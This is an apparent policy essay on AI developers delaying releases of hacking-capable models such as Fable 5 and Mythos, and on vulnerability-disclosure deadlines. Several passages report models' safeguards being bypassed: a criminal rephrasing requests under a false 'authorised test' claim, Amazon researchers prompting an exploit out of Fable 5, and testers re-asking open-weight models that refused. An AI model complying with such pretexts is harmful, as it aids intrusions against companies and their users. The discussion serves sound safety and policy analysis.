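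The general release came on 9 June, a week after Anthropic had last called the safeguards insufficient. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company moved staff from other teams in the month before the launch and doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on the safeguards, which partly explains the timing. So meeting the condition for release depended partly on staffing, and Anthropic might have met it earlier by moving those people in April.

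### What 9 June ended, and for whom

The AI systems that guard Fable 5, which Anthropic calls classifiers, pass risky requests to a weaker model, Opus 4.8. They do the same with apparent attempts to copy Fable 5 by training another model on its answers.

Anthropic reported that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. That average includes people who use the model for spreadsheets and essays, so the share must be far higher for security researchers. In Anthropic's own evaluations, the classifiers stopped Fable 5 from making any progress on hacking tasks, but nobody in those evaluations was trying to get around them. Outside testers tried for more than 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, a way of phrasing requests that unlocks a whole class of forbidden behaviour. AISI made some progress towards one in a short test.

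The release therefore ended the wait for some people and not for others:

| What someone wanted | What they could get after 9 June |
|---|---|
| Help with ordinary programming or writing | Fable 5, except while it was offline from 12 June to 1 July |
| Help finding and exploiting flaws | Answers from Opus 4.8, or Mythos 5 if Anthropic had approved them as a partner |
| Help with biology or chemistry | Answers from Opus 4.8 on most requests, with special access promised to a few researchers |

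For the people in the second and third rows, lasting access control had replaced the delay. Anthropic said that it had prioritized releasing Fable 5 soon, even with safeguards that were too broad, and that it hoped to narrow the classifiers as soon as possible.

The interruption in the first row followed a report by Amazon researchers, who got Fable 5, by prompting it, to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code demonstrating an exploit. The US government responded with the export-control order of 12 June. When Anthropic tested other models, Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all found the same flaws, and every model it tested, including its small Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration.

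The right test is whether the bypass gave attackers anything they could not already get, and Anthropic says it did not. Because the company had a great deal of revenue at stake, an outside body's view counts for more. Anthropic says that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's testing body, examined the old and new safeguards and called them extraordinarily strong. Anthropic still trained a new classifier, which blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also interrupts harmless coding work more often. Mythos 5 came back more slowly. The government approved its return to a set of US organisations on 26 June, while other partners waited.

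### OpenAI's alternative

OpenAI released GPT-5.5, its own model with strong hacking abilities, in April 2026 without withholding it for a comparable period. The public version has safeguards. Security professionals can apply to Trusted Access for Cyber, through which OpenAI checks their identity and gives approved users more freedom for security work. OpenAI also has a specialised version, GPT-5.5-Cyber. By May, Anthropic had a similar scheme for its weaker models, the Cyber Verification Program, which lifts certain safeguards for vetted professionals.

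Under OpenAI's approach ordinary customers don't have to wait, so safeguards must work from the first day, without a period in which only trusted partners can test their limits. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) describes a case in which safeguards failed. A young man in Addis Ababa used two older models, Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, to break into at least 14 companies. He was not very skilled, and edited his CV on the server he used for the attacks. Security researchers who obtained his files counted more than 1,000 sessions, in which GPT-5.2 flagged one violation of its usage policy and Opus 4.5 flagged nine. He told the models that he was running an authorised security test, and when they objected he rephrased his requests.

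An authorised tester and a criminal can send identical requests, so a filter that checks only the requests must either let some criminals through or block many honest users. Fable 5's classifiers do the latter. The way around this is to vet people, which makes access depend on someone's judgement of who deserves it.

### How new the ability was

Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026) reported that by May many people in security thought the alarm had been excessive. The lack of a hacking wave in the first month is weak evidence for this, since ordinary attackers did not have the model. The stronger objections to the alarm are that public models could already find many of the same flaws, and that GPT-5.5 scored about as well as Mythos on several tests and had caused no catastrophe.

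*Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines about fifteen hacking benchmarks into one index. On this index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months). Some testers had seen no difference between the two models because they had used an early version of Mythos Preview, weaker than the one Anthropic gave its partners. Others had used benchmarks on which both models scored near the maximum.

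Those benchmarks mostly measure writing exploits for known flaws. Epoch AI could not tell how much better the model was at finding flaws. The number of serious flaws published by 21 notable organisations was 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May, but Glasswing came with up to $100 million in credits for using the model, and anyone who spends that much more on searching will find more flaws. The start-up AISLE claimed that even some small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. Recognising a flaw is easier than finding it in a large program, so AISLE's claim supports a weaker conclusion than its supporters sometimes draw.

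A better test was curl, a heavily audited data-transfer tool that its maintainers had already scanned with several AI tools. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. The lead maintainer saw no evidence that it did better than the earlier tools.

Anthropic had already conceded on 22 May that many generally available models can find large numbers of flaws, though not the most sophisticated ones, but it wrote that they are worse than Mythos Preview at exploiting them. Epoch AI thinks Mythos Preview is better at finding flaws mainly because it raises fewer false alarms and is better at judging which flaws matter, which saves human reviewers time. Researchers could settle how much better it is by giving it and an older model the same budget on the same code and counting the flaws each finds. If the older model did nearly as well, the case for delaying Mythos Preview would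 rest only on its ability to exploit flaws.

Attackers need to exploit a flaw to do damage, whereas defenders often only need to find it. A public release that helped with finding flaws but not with exploiting them would look attractive, if a classifier could separate the two. Fable 5's classifiers make little distinction between them and also block help with finding flaws, because Anthropic puts it in an ambiguous middle category.

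### How long the lead lasted

Rivals with closed models caught up quickly. Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) reported on 14 May, 37 days after the Mythos announcement, that GPT-5.5-Cyber matched Mythos Preview in outside tests of finding bugs and writing exploits. By late July, four publicly released closed models had finished The Last Ones, with the best two succeeding in 6 and 7 of 10 attempts.

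An attacker can misuse a closed rival model only to the extent that its safeguards fail, so the time until an open-weight model catches up is a better measure of the lead. In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model from June 2026, with earlier closed models. GLM-5.2 did about as well on 70 short hacking tasks as Opus 4.6, released four months earlier, and got about as far in simulated network attacks as Opus 4.5, released nearly seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the lag had been 6 to 10 months. Clark, by then at Anthropic, wrote in his newsletter, Import AI (2026), that the gap between models their makers can control and models anyone can run was shrinking.

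A lag of four to seven months from 7 April would put an open-weight equal of Mythos Preview between early August and early November. AISI warned against this kind of projection because the lag it measured predates the jump in April. Later evidence suggests that the lag is nearer the longer end of that range. Barry, of Epoch AI, put the best open-weight model for hacking, GLM-5.3, 6 to 7 months behind the closed models. On general ability, Epoch AI found an average lag of only about four months since January 2026. Open-weight developers seem slower to catch up in hacking than in general ability, probably because their models are still weak at writing exploits, where Mythos Preview's lead was largest.

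Meanwhile, the closed models kept improving. In February, AISI estimated that the length of the hacking tasks a model can complete alone was doubling every 4.7 months. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both beat that trend.

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported on 1 December that two OpenAI models had broken into its hardest simulated network in every completed run. Unlike The Last Ones, this network had strong security controls, and AISI had planted no route into it. The typical run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026). AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and nobody was responding to alarms. A configuration mistake also gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended.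 Even so, by winter other models had overtaken Mythos Preview, which defenders had spent the summer preparing for.

### What the delay bought

The 63-day delay gave Glasswing's partners the kind of head start described in the last section, and Mosk's figures show that they used it to find more flaws. The delay also gave Anthropic time to build classifiers that it did not have in April. The classifiers may have been the larger benefit, because they remain useful after 9 June. If Anthropic had released Mythos Preview on 7 April without strong safeguards, beginners would have had its exploit-writing skill from that day. The open-weight lag suggests that they would otherwise have waited until the autumn or later.

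Comparing the delay with an April release under the safeguards of the time is harder. Those safeguards would have stopped some misuse, but nobody outside Anthropic can say how much. OpenAI's release of GPT-5.5 is the closest thing to an experiment, and Epoch AI notes that no disaster followed. But GPT-5.5 was worse at writing exploits, so its record is only weak evidence of what Mythos Preview would have done.

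Outsiders also reportedly gained unauthorised access to Mythos Preview through a vendor while its release was delayed. Such access is a smaller problem than stolen weights, because the model still runs on servers the developer controls, and the developer can cut the intruders off once it notices them. But intruders could get in through the suppliers or staff of any organisation with early access, so widening a programme like Glasswing protects more systems but also makes unauthorised access more likely.

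Uren concludes that trying to keep dangerous models from bad actors is an unwinnable battle, and that governments should prepare for a world in which everyone has a model like Mythos 5 on a desktop computer. This is a strong argument against relying on permanent restriction, but a weaker one against a delay, which only has to last until defenders have prepared. Uren's example also involves ordinary break-ins with older models that nobody was proposing to withhold by then. It does show that the poorly defended companies in most danger needed better basic security more than they needed Anthropic to wait.

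### A model that rivals will match in weeks

Suppose a developer has a model like Mythos Preview and expects a competitor to release an equally capable one within five weeks. If the competitor's model has good safeguards, attackers gain little from it, and delaying still keeps the developer's model from them. If it has no safeguards, attackers will have the same capability within five weeks whatever the developer does.

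In the second situation, the value of the delay depends only on what defenders can finish in that time. At the illustrative rates Commey uses, a five-week window gives a real head start about one time in five. The odds improve if the developer has already found the flaws, checked them and warned the maintainers, so partners can spend the five weeks installing patches instead of searching for flaws. A short delay therefore suits a developer that has prepared before announcing the model, because recruiting partners afterwards uses up part of a window that may be very short.

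Developers could also agree to delay releases together. Anthropic is drafting a shared scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It would score each jailbreak on how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort it needs, and how easily others could find it. Laboratories could then agree on which failures justify holding a model back, and none would lose customers by being the only cautious one. But a developer outside the agreement can end everyone's delay by publishing a comparable model. Two people with no obligation to OpenAI, for example, published a full-size copy of GPT-2.

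### Open weights, which nobody can recall

A developer that publishes a model's weights can no longer switch the model off, and AISI points out that it also can't monitor use, ban users or fix safeguards. Anyone who holds the weights can often easily undo the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests. AISI's testers didn't need to undo this training in DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese open-weight model, because when it occasionally refused a hacking task, they could just ask again.

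The time before release matters more for open weights than for a hosted model, because only then can the developer still act on what it learns. The Chinese company Moonshot AI made its Kimi K3 model available on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. UK AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested the model between those dates. On 23 July, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported that the model's safeguards had not stopped it from attempting exploits or attacks. Kimi K3 finished The Last Ones in 1 of 10 attempts. TechInformed confirms that Moonshot then published the weights.

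The assessment stressed that Kimi K3 was well behind the best American models. On a benchmark of 41 flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, it never managed to run arbitrary code, while the best models did so on 20 of the 41 on average. But the testers had switched off the American models' safeguards, which an attacker cannot do. A comparison with the best open-weight model already available is more useful for deciding whether to delay an open release.

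CAISI had judged GLM-5.2 to be probably the most capable open-weight model for hacking when it came out. Kimi K3 scored 32% on the Chrome benchmark, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2, and on average reached step 17 of The Last Ones, compared with step 11. Publishing Kimi K3 gave attackers a moderate but permanent improvement.

An eleven-day gap is long enough for a preliminary test but far too short for anyone to build defences. A developer could lengthen it by offering the model only through its own servers for some months, watching for misuse, and publishing the weights once another open model of similar ability existed. Waiting until then would limit the extra harm from publishing, but it would also delay the benefits of open weights, which let people run a model privately and cheaply. AISI estimates that a long simulated attack costs about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro,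 compared with $85 with Opus 4.6. Defenders benefit from these lower prices as much as attackers do.

The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports a disagreement over whether attackers or defenders benefit more. Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, whose team used GLM-5.2 against the intruder of July 2026, says that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. Henry Papadatos, of the nonprofit SaferAI, calls that overstated, because a ransomware crew can change its tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. Papadatos's argument is stronger for hospitals, and Delangue's is stronger for software companies with skilled staff.

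Governments have little control over open releases. The voluntary White House framework for reviewing certain closed models for hacking risk reportedly doesn't cover open ones so far. Releasing a hosted model can also help others build open ones. The Decoder reports that an American official has accused Moonshot of distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers, in this case Claude's. If the accusation is right, putting a strong model on sale shortens the time until an open copy exists. This is a reason for Fable 5 to have a classifier against distillation, and it adds a hard-to-measure benefit to delaying general release.

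### A biology model, where no patch exists

Early access is valuable in software because a defender can remove the flaw. Anthropic's launch of Fable 5 raised a case in which this isn't possible. Anthropic tested whether Mythos 5 could predict how a genetic change would affect the assembly of the outer shell of adeno-associated viruses, small viruses that researchers use to carry gene therapies into cells. The test used unpublished designs from the company Dyno Therapeutics so that the model could not have seen the answers. Mythos-class models, which Anthropic had not trained for the task, did better than sophisticated protein models.

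Shell assembly is the simplest viral trait to predict here, and predicting it is far from designing a dangerous virus. Anthropic still saw this ability as a possible step towards designing one. It had previously blocked only a narrow set of questions about biological weapons, but it was no longer confident that this was enough, so Fable 5 passes most biology and chemistry requests to Opus 4.8.

If Anthropic had instead given the model to a few trusted biologists for 63 days and then released it to everyone, the head start would not have protected the public from a new virus on day 64, because nobody can send a patch to eight billion people. The biologists would probably have done useful work. Anthropic says that Mythos 5 sped up parts of its own drug design about tenfold, and that 9 of 14 protein targets yielded strong candidates. But early access to a model does not tell anyone which virus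 to prepare for. Even when the virus was known, in the COVID-19 pandemic, the fastest vaccine effort in history took nearly eleven months from the publication of the genome to the first approval of a fully tested vaccine.

A delay can still help if people use it to build protection that works against many threats, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA, better detection of outbreaks, or stocks of protective equipment. These take months or years to build, and the work would fall mostly to governments and public health agencies, not to an AI laboratory's early customers. If they aren't building anything, the delay postpones the risk without reducing it, and also postpones treatments for people who are ill now.

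Delaying a release has some value by itself, because it postpones any attacks the model would make possible, and the developer may use the time to improve its safeguards. Anthropic's plan for Fable 5 is consistent with this. The company will let a small number of life-science researchers use the model without the biology and chemistry safeguards, and intends to expand the programme as the safeguards improve. Others will have to wait until the company can tell legitimate research from dangerous research, regardless of whether countermeasures have been developed.

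A government reviewing such a delay could ask the developer which countermeasure the delay is meant to allow time for and who is building it. If the developer has no answer, the restriction is lasting access control, and the developer should defend it as such, including the burden on every researcher the filter blocks.

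## Delaying a warning about a software flaw

Withholding a warning usually concerns one flaw and one maintainer, so it is a smaller decision than withholding a model like Mythos Preview, which affects everyone who might use the model. But researchers have argued about withholding warnings for more than twenty years and have more evidence about it than about withholding models.

### From a private report to publication

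Coordinated disclosure usually takes five steps:

1. The finder confirms that the flaw is real and reports it privately to the maintainer.
2. A deadline starts to run, after which the finder may publish even if no patch exists.
3. The maintainer writes, tests and releases a patch, usually with a short public warning.
4. The finder waits while users install the patch.
5. The finder publishes the full technical details.

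When AI finds a flaw, Anthropic and OpenAI both normally have people check it first, and Anthropic includes a suggested patch where it can. If a maintainer doesn't answer, Anthropic's new policy is to take the report to an outside coordinator after 15 days instead of 30.

Researchers now disagree about waiting after a patch to publish a flaw's details. Until November 2026, Project Zero allowed 30 days. In examples from its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, a patch on day 47 after the report led to publication on day 77, and a patch on day 83 led to publication on day 113. Under the new rule, both flaws become public on day 90. Silvanovich writes that attackers can now work out a flaw from its patch almost immediately, so the wait can give users a false sense of secrecy. The new rule also rewards fast patching, since users get 43 days before the details appear if the vendor patches on day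 47, but only seven if it patches on day 83.

Anthropic kept the wait but cut it from about 45 days to 30 for flaws it reports from 1 January 2027, according to its *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026). The 45-day wait still applies to earlier reports. The company may shorten the wait if the details are already public, or lengthen it if the patch is unusually hard to install.

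A second confusion predates the new policy. Garrity's *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* pointed out that Anthropic promised to share details after 90 days or after a patch, whichever came first, but also promised to wait 45 days after a patch. The new policy repeats both promises with shorter periods. The most likely reading is that Anthropic tells defenders about a flaw once a patch exists and publishes the full technical explanation later. That fits the OpenSSL flaw, though in that case the explanation came 69 days after the patch.

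### Fixed deadlines and an open-ended one

OpenAI has no standard disclosure deadline. Its *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (June 2025) left timelines "open-ended by default" because the company expected its models to find more flaws of increasing complexity, which could take longer to fix. Anthropic and Project Zero also expected AI to find many more flaws, but concluded that vendors had less time because other people's models would find the same ones.

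| | Project Zero | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to fix a flaw | 90 days, falling to 60 in February 2027 and 30 in January 2028 | 90 days; from January 2027, 30 days for serious flaws and 45 for others | No set limit |
| Extra time | Rare exceptions | 14 days if a fix is close, longer for some hard cases | As agreed |
| Wait between patch and full details | None | 45 days, or 30 for flaws reported from January 2027 | Usually until the vendor consents |
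| Flaw that attackers already use | 7 days | 7 days, with 7 more possible | May publish without consent |

OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) still lets it publish a flaw without the vendor's permission if the vendor can't be reached, is unlikely to act or has been careless, among other reasons. But the vendor doesn't know when that would happen, so OpenAI gives up the pressure a known date would put on vendors, which matters most with those who are putting off the work.

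A deadline also puts little pressure on vendors if the finder lets it pass. Project Zero had extended its deadlines in 10 of 2,103 cases by July 2025. Garrity counted ten Anthropic findings past 90 days in June 2026, with 168 more due to reach that deadline within a month. In November, Anthropic acknowledged that some serious flaws were past the deadline and still undisclosed, and gave their maintainers another 30 days. Anthropic may have had good reasons in individual cases, but before November vendors had grounds to treat its 90-day deadline as flexible.

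Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Cuts Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days For Serious Bugs* notes that the fixed-deadline policies also differ over severity. Project Zero gives every flaw the same time because severity doesn't affect how likely an attacker is to find it. Anthropic gives less time for worse flaws. A severe flaw does more damage both if an attacker finds it while it is secret and if the finder publishes it before it is patched, so severity alone doesn't settle whether the deadline should be shorter or longer.

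Anthropic's version also has a practical weakness. It generally accepts the maintainer's view of severity, so a maintainer can gain 15 days by rating a flaw as moderate. Maintainers already rate flaws lower than Claude does. Among findings that both had rated, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical, and maintainers rated only 51.3% that way (Garrity, 2026, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*). Claude may exaggerate severity, but the new deadlines will make this harder to judge because they give maintainers a reason to rate flaws lower.

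### Whether publication makes vendors faster

The best-known measurement of how disclosure affects patching is by Arora, Krishnan, Telang and Yang (2010), in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*. They used records from CERT/CC and the website SecurityFocus to compare flaws that were already public with flaws that were still secret. At any given moment, a vendor that had not yet patched was nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch if the flaw was public. Open-source projects patched faster than companies selling closed software. The data are old, and most of today's maintainers face far more reports, so the size of the effect may well have changed.

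Project Zero's own record also suggests that deadlines speed up fixes. Between February 2015 and July 2025, vendors fixed 1,629 of 1,927 flaws within 90 days and another 238 within a 14-day grace period. One vendor responded 40% faster over seven years, and another doubled how often it released security updates. Project Zero chose these examples, and there is no comparison group. The team also acknowledges that some vendors put its reports ahead of reports without a deadline, so part of the gain may have come from delaying fixes for other flaws. If every finder sets a 30-day deadline, vendors can't speed up by putting one finder's reports first.

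Eric Rescorla (2005) raised a more basic doubt in *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea?* A patch shows attackers the flaw, so if none of them would have found it otherwise, the researcher has made things worse for everyone who hasn't installed the patch. Finding flaws helps if attackers would have found the same ones, or if researchers remove so many that noticeably fewer remain. Rescorla found no clear evidence of such a decline in the records of published flaws.

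*Milk or Wine* (Ozment and Schechter, 2006) found that reports of flaws in the oldest code of the operating system OpenBSD declined over the years. AI could make this decline much steeper, since a model can search a whole program at once. According to *The Oracle's Gambit*, Mozilla used Mythos Preview to find and fix 271 flaws in Firefox before the model's public release. Nobody knows how many remained. One way to find out would be to run a later model of similar ability on the same code and see how many new flaws it reports.

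### How often two people find the same flaw

Rescorla's doubt and the case for long deadlines both depend on how often other people find the same flaw, and both are strongest when nobody else would have found it.

Two studies from 2017 gave very different rates of rediscovery. In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, Ablon and Bogart of the research organisation RAND studied more than 200 exploits that a private group had collected over 14 years. They estimated the 5.7% yearly rate that Lbath and colleagues cite, and an average exploit lifetime of 6.9 years. In *Taking Stock*, Herr, Schneier and Morris examined records of more than 4,300 flaws in products such as Firefox, Chrome and Android, and found that 15% to 20% had a second, separate finder within a year. For Android, the share reached about 14% within 60 days and 20% within 90.

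The studies measured different things. RAND could see a rediscovery only when someone published the flaw, so it missed any attacker who found a flaw and kept it secret. Herr and colleagues counted reports on popular software, where many researchers search the same code with similar tools, so their rate is probably too high for obscure programs. Over 90 days, a flaw has roughly a 1.4% chance of being made public by someone else at RAND's rate, and a one in five chance of being found by someone else at the Android rate.

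In 2026 the evidence moved towards the higher figure. Anthropic reports more rediscovery as models improve, but publishes no rate. Garrity found that maintainers had patched 18 of Anthropic's findings before Anthropic reported them, at a time when Anthropic's ledger listed 202 as fixed. Some of those 18 fixes may have been accidental, since maintainers sometimes remove a flaw while rewriting code. The count could also miss rediscoveries, because the ledger doesn't record a second finder who never files a report.

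Nearly all these collisions are between researchers, though, and they endanger users only when one of the finders is an attacker. Mosk's data show no surge in attacks on the flaws that Glasswing's partners published, which suggests that by October attackers were not yet rediscovering flaws as fast as researchers. That could change quickly as open-weight models improve.

A higher rate of rediscovery doesn't by itself justify a 30-day deadline. Suppose a vendor can fix 70 of 100 flaws in 30 days and needs 90 days for the rest. Publishing everything on day 30 tells attackers about 30 unfixed flaws. If publication waits until day 90, attackers know only about the flaws they find themselves. At the Android rate, somebody else would find about 6 of the 30, and that person would often be another researcher. The short deadline is better only if it gets the vendor to fix many more of the 100 flaws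 in the first month.

Project Zero used to argue that a published report rarely gave attackers much, because it usually described only one of the flaws needed for an attack, and turning it into a working attack took considerable skill. Silvanovich's own account of how quickly models now write exploits weakens that argument. The gradual move to 30 days is a partial concession, because vendors told Project Zero that an immediate change would expose unfixed flaws while they were still improving their processes.

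### The PHP flaws of October 2026

Two flaws in PHP, the programming language behind about 70% of websites, tested these arguments in practice. Calif used OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol to find a critical one, and the security firm Wiz independently found and reported both, according to OpenAI's *Patch the Planet*. In the worst case, an attacker could take over a server without logging in. The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) explains that one flaw occurred when a request reached PHP's memory limit at the wrong moment, leaving behind half-finished data that PHP later treated as valid.

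According to The Vanguard USA's *PHP2Shell*, which draws on WIRED's reporting, people had identified some of the underlying faults in 2024 but judged them too complicated to exploit. AI tools helped researchers build working exploits in early August 2026, and the maintainers released a fix about eleven weeks later, on 21 October. EconoTimes' *PHP Moves Security Fixes Forward After Vulnerability IDs Leak* (2026) reports that decisions by consensus and a shortage of specialists had slowed work on one of the flaws for months.

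The secrecy held for most of that time, even though at least two teams knew about the flaws. Near the end, identifiers for the flaws leaked, and the PHP project brought its release forward. *How the security community found the PHP flaws* (Krazit, 2026) describes the process as nearly a model of cooperation that broke down at the critical moment. Cloudflare, a company that filters web traffic, had protections running about nine hours before publication. It saw thousands of attack attempts in the ten hours before the announcement, tens of thousands in the 45 minutes after it, and later millions. The early attackers might have learned of the flaws from the leak or found them independently, but nobody has shown which.

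The extent of the damage is uncertain. On the first day, Krebs on Security's *Widespread PHP Flaw May Cause Many Site Outages Today* (2026) reported that attackers were already exploiting the flaws, but three days later the PHP Foundation said it had seen no successful attack. Britain took 32 government services offline, mostly as a precaution.

Under a strict 30-day limit, flaws affecting a very large part of the web would have become public in September, before any fix existed. Anthropic's new policy allows extra time in such cases and Project Zero still grants rare exceptions, so both might have waited. A strict limit might have pushed the maintainers to resolve their disagreements sooner, but it would not have fixed their shortage of specialists.

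OpenAI drew a general procedure from the case. *AI-found bugs are expected to rise* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the procedure has five stages and lets the maintainers decide who learns of a flaw first.

### Meltdown and Spectre: who was inside the embargo

Chipmakers made that choice in 2017, and many people thought they made it badly. On 1 June, Jann Horn of Project Zero reported to Intel, AMD and Arm that programs could trick a processor into leaking data it should keep private. Modern processors guess what work is coming and do it early, and the work they later discard can leave traces that reveal private data. Two attacks use these traces. Spectre tricks a program into leaking its own memory, and Meltdown lets an ordinary program read the operating system's memory. On a cloud server, where customers share a machine, one customer might read another's data.

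Chips can't easily be changed once people own them, so operating-system makers, cloud companies and browser makers had to work around the flaws. Project Zero allowed 216 days, its longest extension. The chipmakers, large companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Apple, and some suppliers of the Linux operating system knew about the flaws during the embargo. Intel also told certain customers, including the Chinese companies Lenovo and Alibaba, according to the *Wall Street Journal*.

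US-CERT, the US government's computer emergency response team, learned from the public reports. Intel later told Congress that it had seen no sign of attacks that would have called for notifying the government. Developers of FreeBSD, a free operating system, heard in late December, only days before the public reports, while OpenBSD's developers heard nothing in advance. The hosting company DigitalOcean complained that Intel's embargo had kept it from understanding how its customers would be affected. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior Linux developer, said that Intel had kept the Linux suppliers it informed from working together.

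The embargo was due to end on 9 January 2018. Outsiders noticed odd, urgent changes to Linux, an AMD engineer's public message hinted at the cause, and the news site The Register reported a serious processor flaw on 2 January. The companies disclosed the flaw the next day. Large cloud providers had already protected most of their machines, and the rest of the industry began protecting theirs that week.

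Nobody has reported an attack that used either flaw during the seven-month embargo, so in that sense the secrecy worked. Other researchers, including a team at Graz University of Technology, independently found both flaws in the same year, although the design behind them was about twenty years old. A common starting point, such as a newly published technique, can lead several people to look in the same place at the same time, even without AI.

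The companies needed some secrecy, since a warning in June would have told attackers about a flaw in nearly every computer. The exclusions are harder to defend, because developers of operating systems with fewer users also need time to write fixes. FreeBSD's volunteers would have made better use of a few months than a few days. But each additional group told makes a leak more likely, so someone has to choose whom to include. Akrites, which the Linux Foundation launched in June 2026 with about 20 founding members, is an attempt to settle that choice before the next emergency. *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on disclosure rules, describes it as a shared response team with one standard disclosure process for critical open-source projects.

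### EternalBlue and WannaCry: a state keeps a flaw

A government may hold back a warning because it wants to use the flaw. EternalBlue exploited the part of Windows that shares files over a network, and gave an attacker control of a machine without its owner clicking on anything. The *Washington Post* reported that the US National Security Agency (NSA) used it for more than five years, and that some officials worried it was so dangerous that the agency should tell Microsoft about the flaw.

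The agency reportedly told Microsoft only after learning that someone had stolen its tools. Microsoft released a patch on 14 March 2017. A group called the Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue on 14 April, 31 days after the patch. On 12 May, WannaCry, a program that locks files and demands payment, used EternalBlue to spread by itself to more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries. In England it disrupted at least 81 of 236 National Health Service trusts, according to the National Audit Office. Marcus Hutchins, who now warns that short deadlines will burn out maintainers, stopped most of the spread by registering a web address that the program checked before running.

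The victims had a patch available for 59 days, and the health service's digital agency had urged trusts to install it. Earlier disclosure would have given them years instead of weeks, though it would not have made them install the patch faster. Many machines would have been replaced or updated in that time. The NSA would have lost the intelligence it gathered over those years, which outsiders can't assess.

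RAND's rediscovery rate also understates the risk for a state that exploits the flaws it keeps secret, because a rival can steal the exploit or catch it in use as well as find the same flaw. Symantec, a security company, reported in 2019 that a group linked to China had been using versions of NSA tools by March 2016, a year before the leak. The group's attack relied on one of the flaws that Microsoft patched in March 2017. Symantec thought the group might have built its version after observing an NSA attack. Each use of a secret exploit can reveal it, a risk that researchers who only report flaws don't face.

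### How the US government decides

American agencies use the Vulnerabilities Equities Process to decide whether to disclose a software flaw or keep it secret. An "equity" is an agency's interest in the outcome. The process dates from around 2010, and the White House published its rules in November 2017, six months after the WannaCry attack.

An agency that obtains a new flaw that isn't publicly known submits it to a secretariat run by the NSA. The secretariat tells the other agencies, which have five working days to claim an interest. Interested agencies discuss the case, and a review board then decides whether to disclose the flaw. The board includes the intelligence agencies and the Defense Department, but also departments with more to protect, such as Commerce, Energy and Homeland Security. It aims for consensus and votes if it can't reach one, and an outvoted agency can appeal to the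 National Security Council. If the board chooses disclosure, the vendor should usually be told within seven working days. The board must reconsider each year any flaw it keeps secret.

Members consider how widely people use the product, how much harm an attacker could do, how valuable the flaw is for intelligence, and how likely others are to find it. Michael Hayden, a former NSA director, has described the last test as "nobody but us", meaning that a flaw is safer to keep secret if only the United States has the skill to exploit it. AI weakens this test because it can give others that skill. Most human attackers could not exploit the PHP faults of 2024, but two years later models helped several teams do so. A flaw that passed the test at one annual review could fail it well before the next, so the board should probably review it again whenever a much stronger model comes out.

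Outsiders can't check how well the process works. Agreements with foreign partners or contractors can exempt a flaw from it. The first public count, which Congress had required, showed that the government disclosed 39 flaws in 2023, ten of which it had considered in earlier years. It didn't show how many flaws agencies kept secret, so outsiders can't tell whether the government discloses most flaws, as officials have long maintained.

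### The duty to report exploited flaws in Europe

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act takes away much of manufacturers' choice about whether to delay a warning. Since 11 September 2026, companies that sell software or connected devices in the EU have had to report any flaw in their products that they know attackers are using. Most of the Act's other duties start in December 2027.

A manufacturer must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning about the attacks, and a fuller notification within 72 hours that describes the general nature of the flaw and any protective steps. It must send a final report within 14 days of a fix or workaround becoming available. Reports go through a single online platform to the national computer-security team in the manufacturer's home country and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The manufacturer must also tell affected users. Fines can reach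 €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, but small companies can't be fined for missing the 24-hour deadline.

The manufacturer can't postpone its report, but the national team that receives it can wait before passing it on. Normally the team passes the report without delay to its counterparts in the other member states where the product is sold. It may wait in exceptional circumstances, at the manufacturer's request and for no longer than strictly necessary, for example while the manufacturer and a researcher are coordinating disclosure. It must then tell ENISA why it is waiting and when it expects to pass the report on.

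In rarer cases, even ENISA gets only an outline at first. The manufacturer can ask for this if attackers have used the flaw in just one member state, if sharing the details would harm that state's essential interests, or if spreading them would create a serious and immediate risk.

More than 50 security experts objected to the plan in an open letter in October 2023. They warned that dozens of government agencies would gain access to a live database of products with unpatched flaws. Intelligence services could use it, criminals would have a reason to break into it, and researchers might report less if governments learned of a flaw before anyone could fix it. There is some evidence from China for the concern about intelligence services. Since 2021 China has required companies to report flaws to a ministry within 48 hours, and *Sleight of Hand* (Cary and Del Rosso, 2023) found that the reports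 also reach bodies connected to its main intelligence service.

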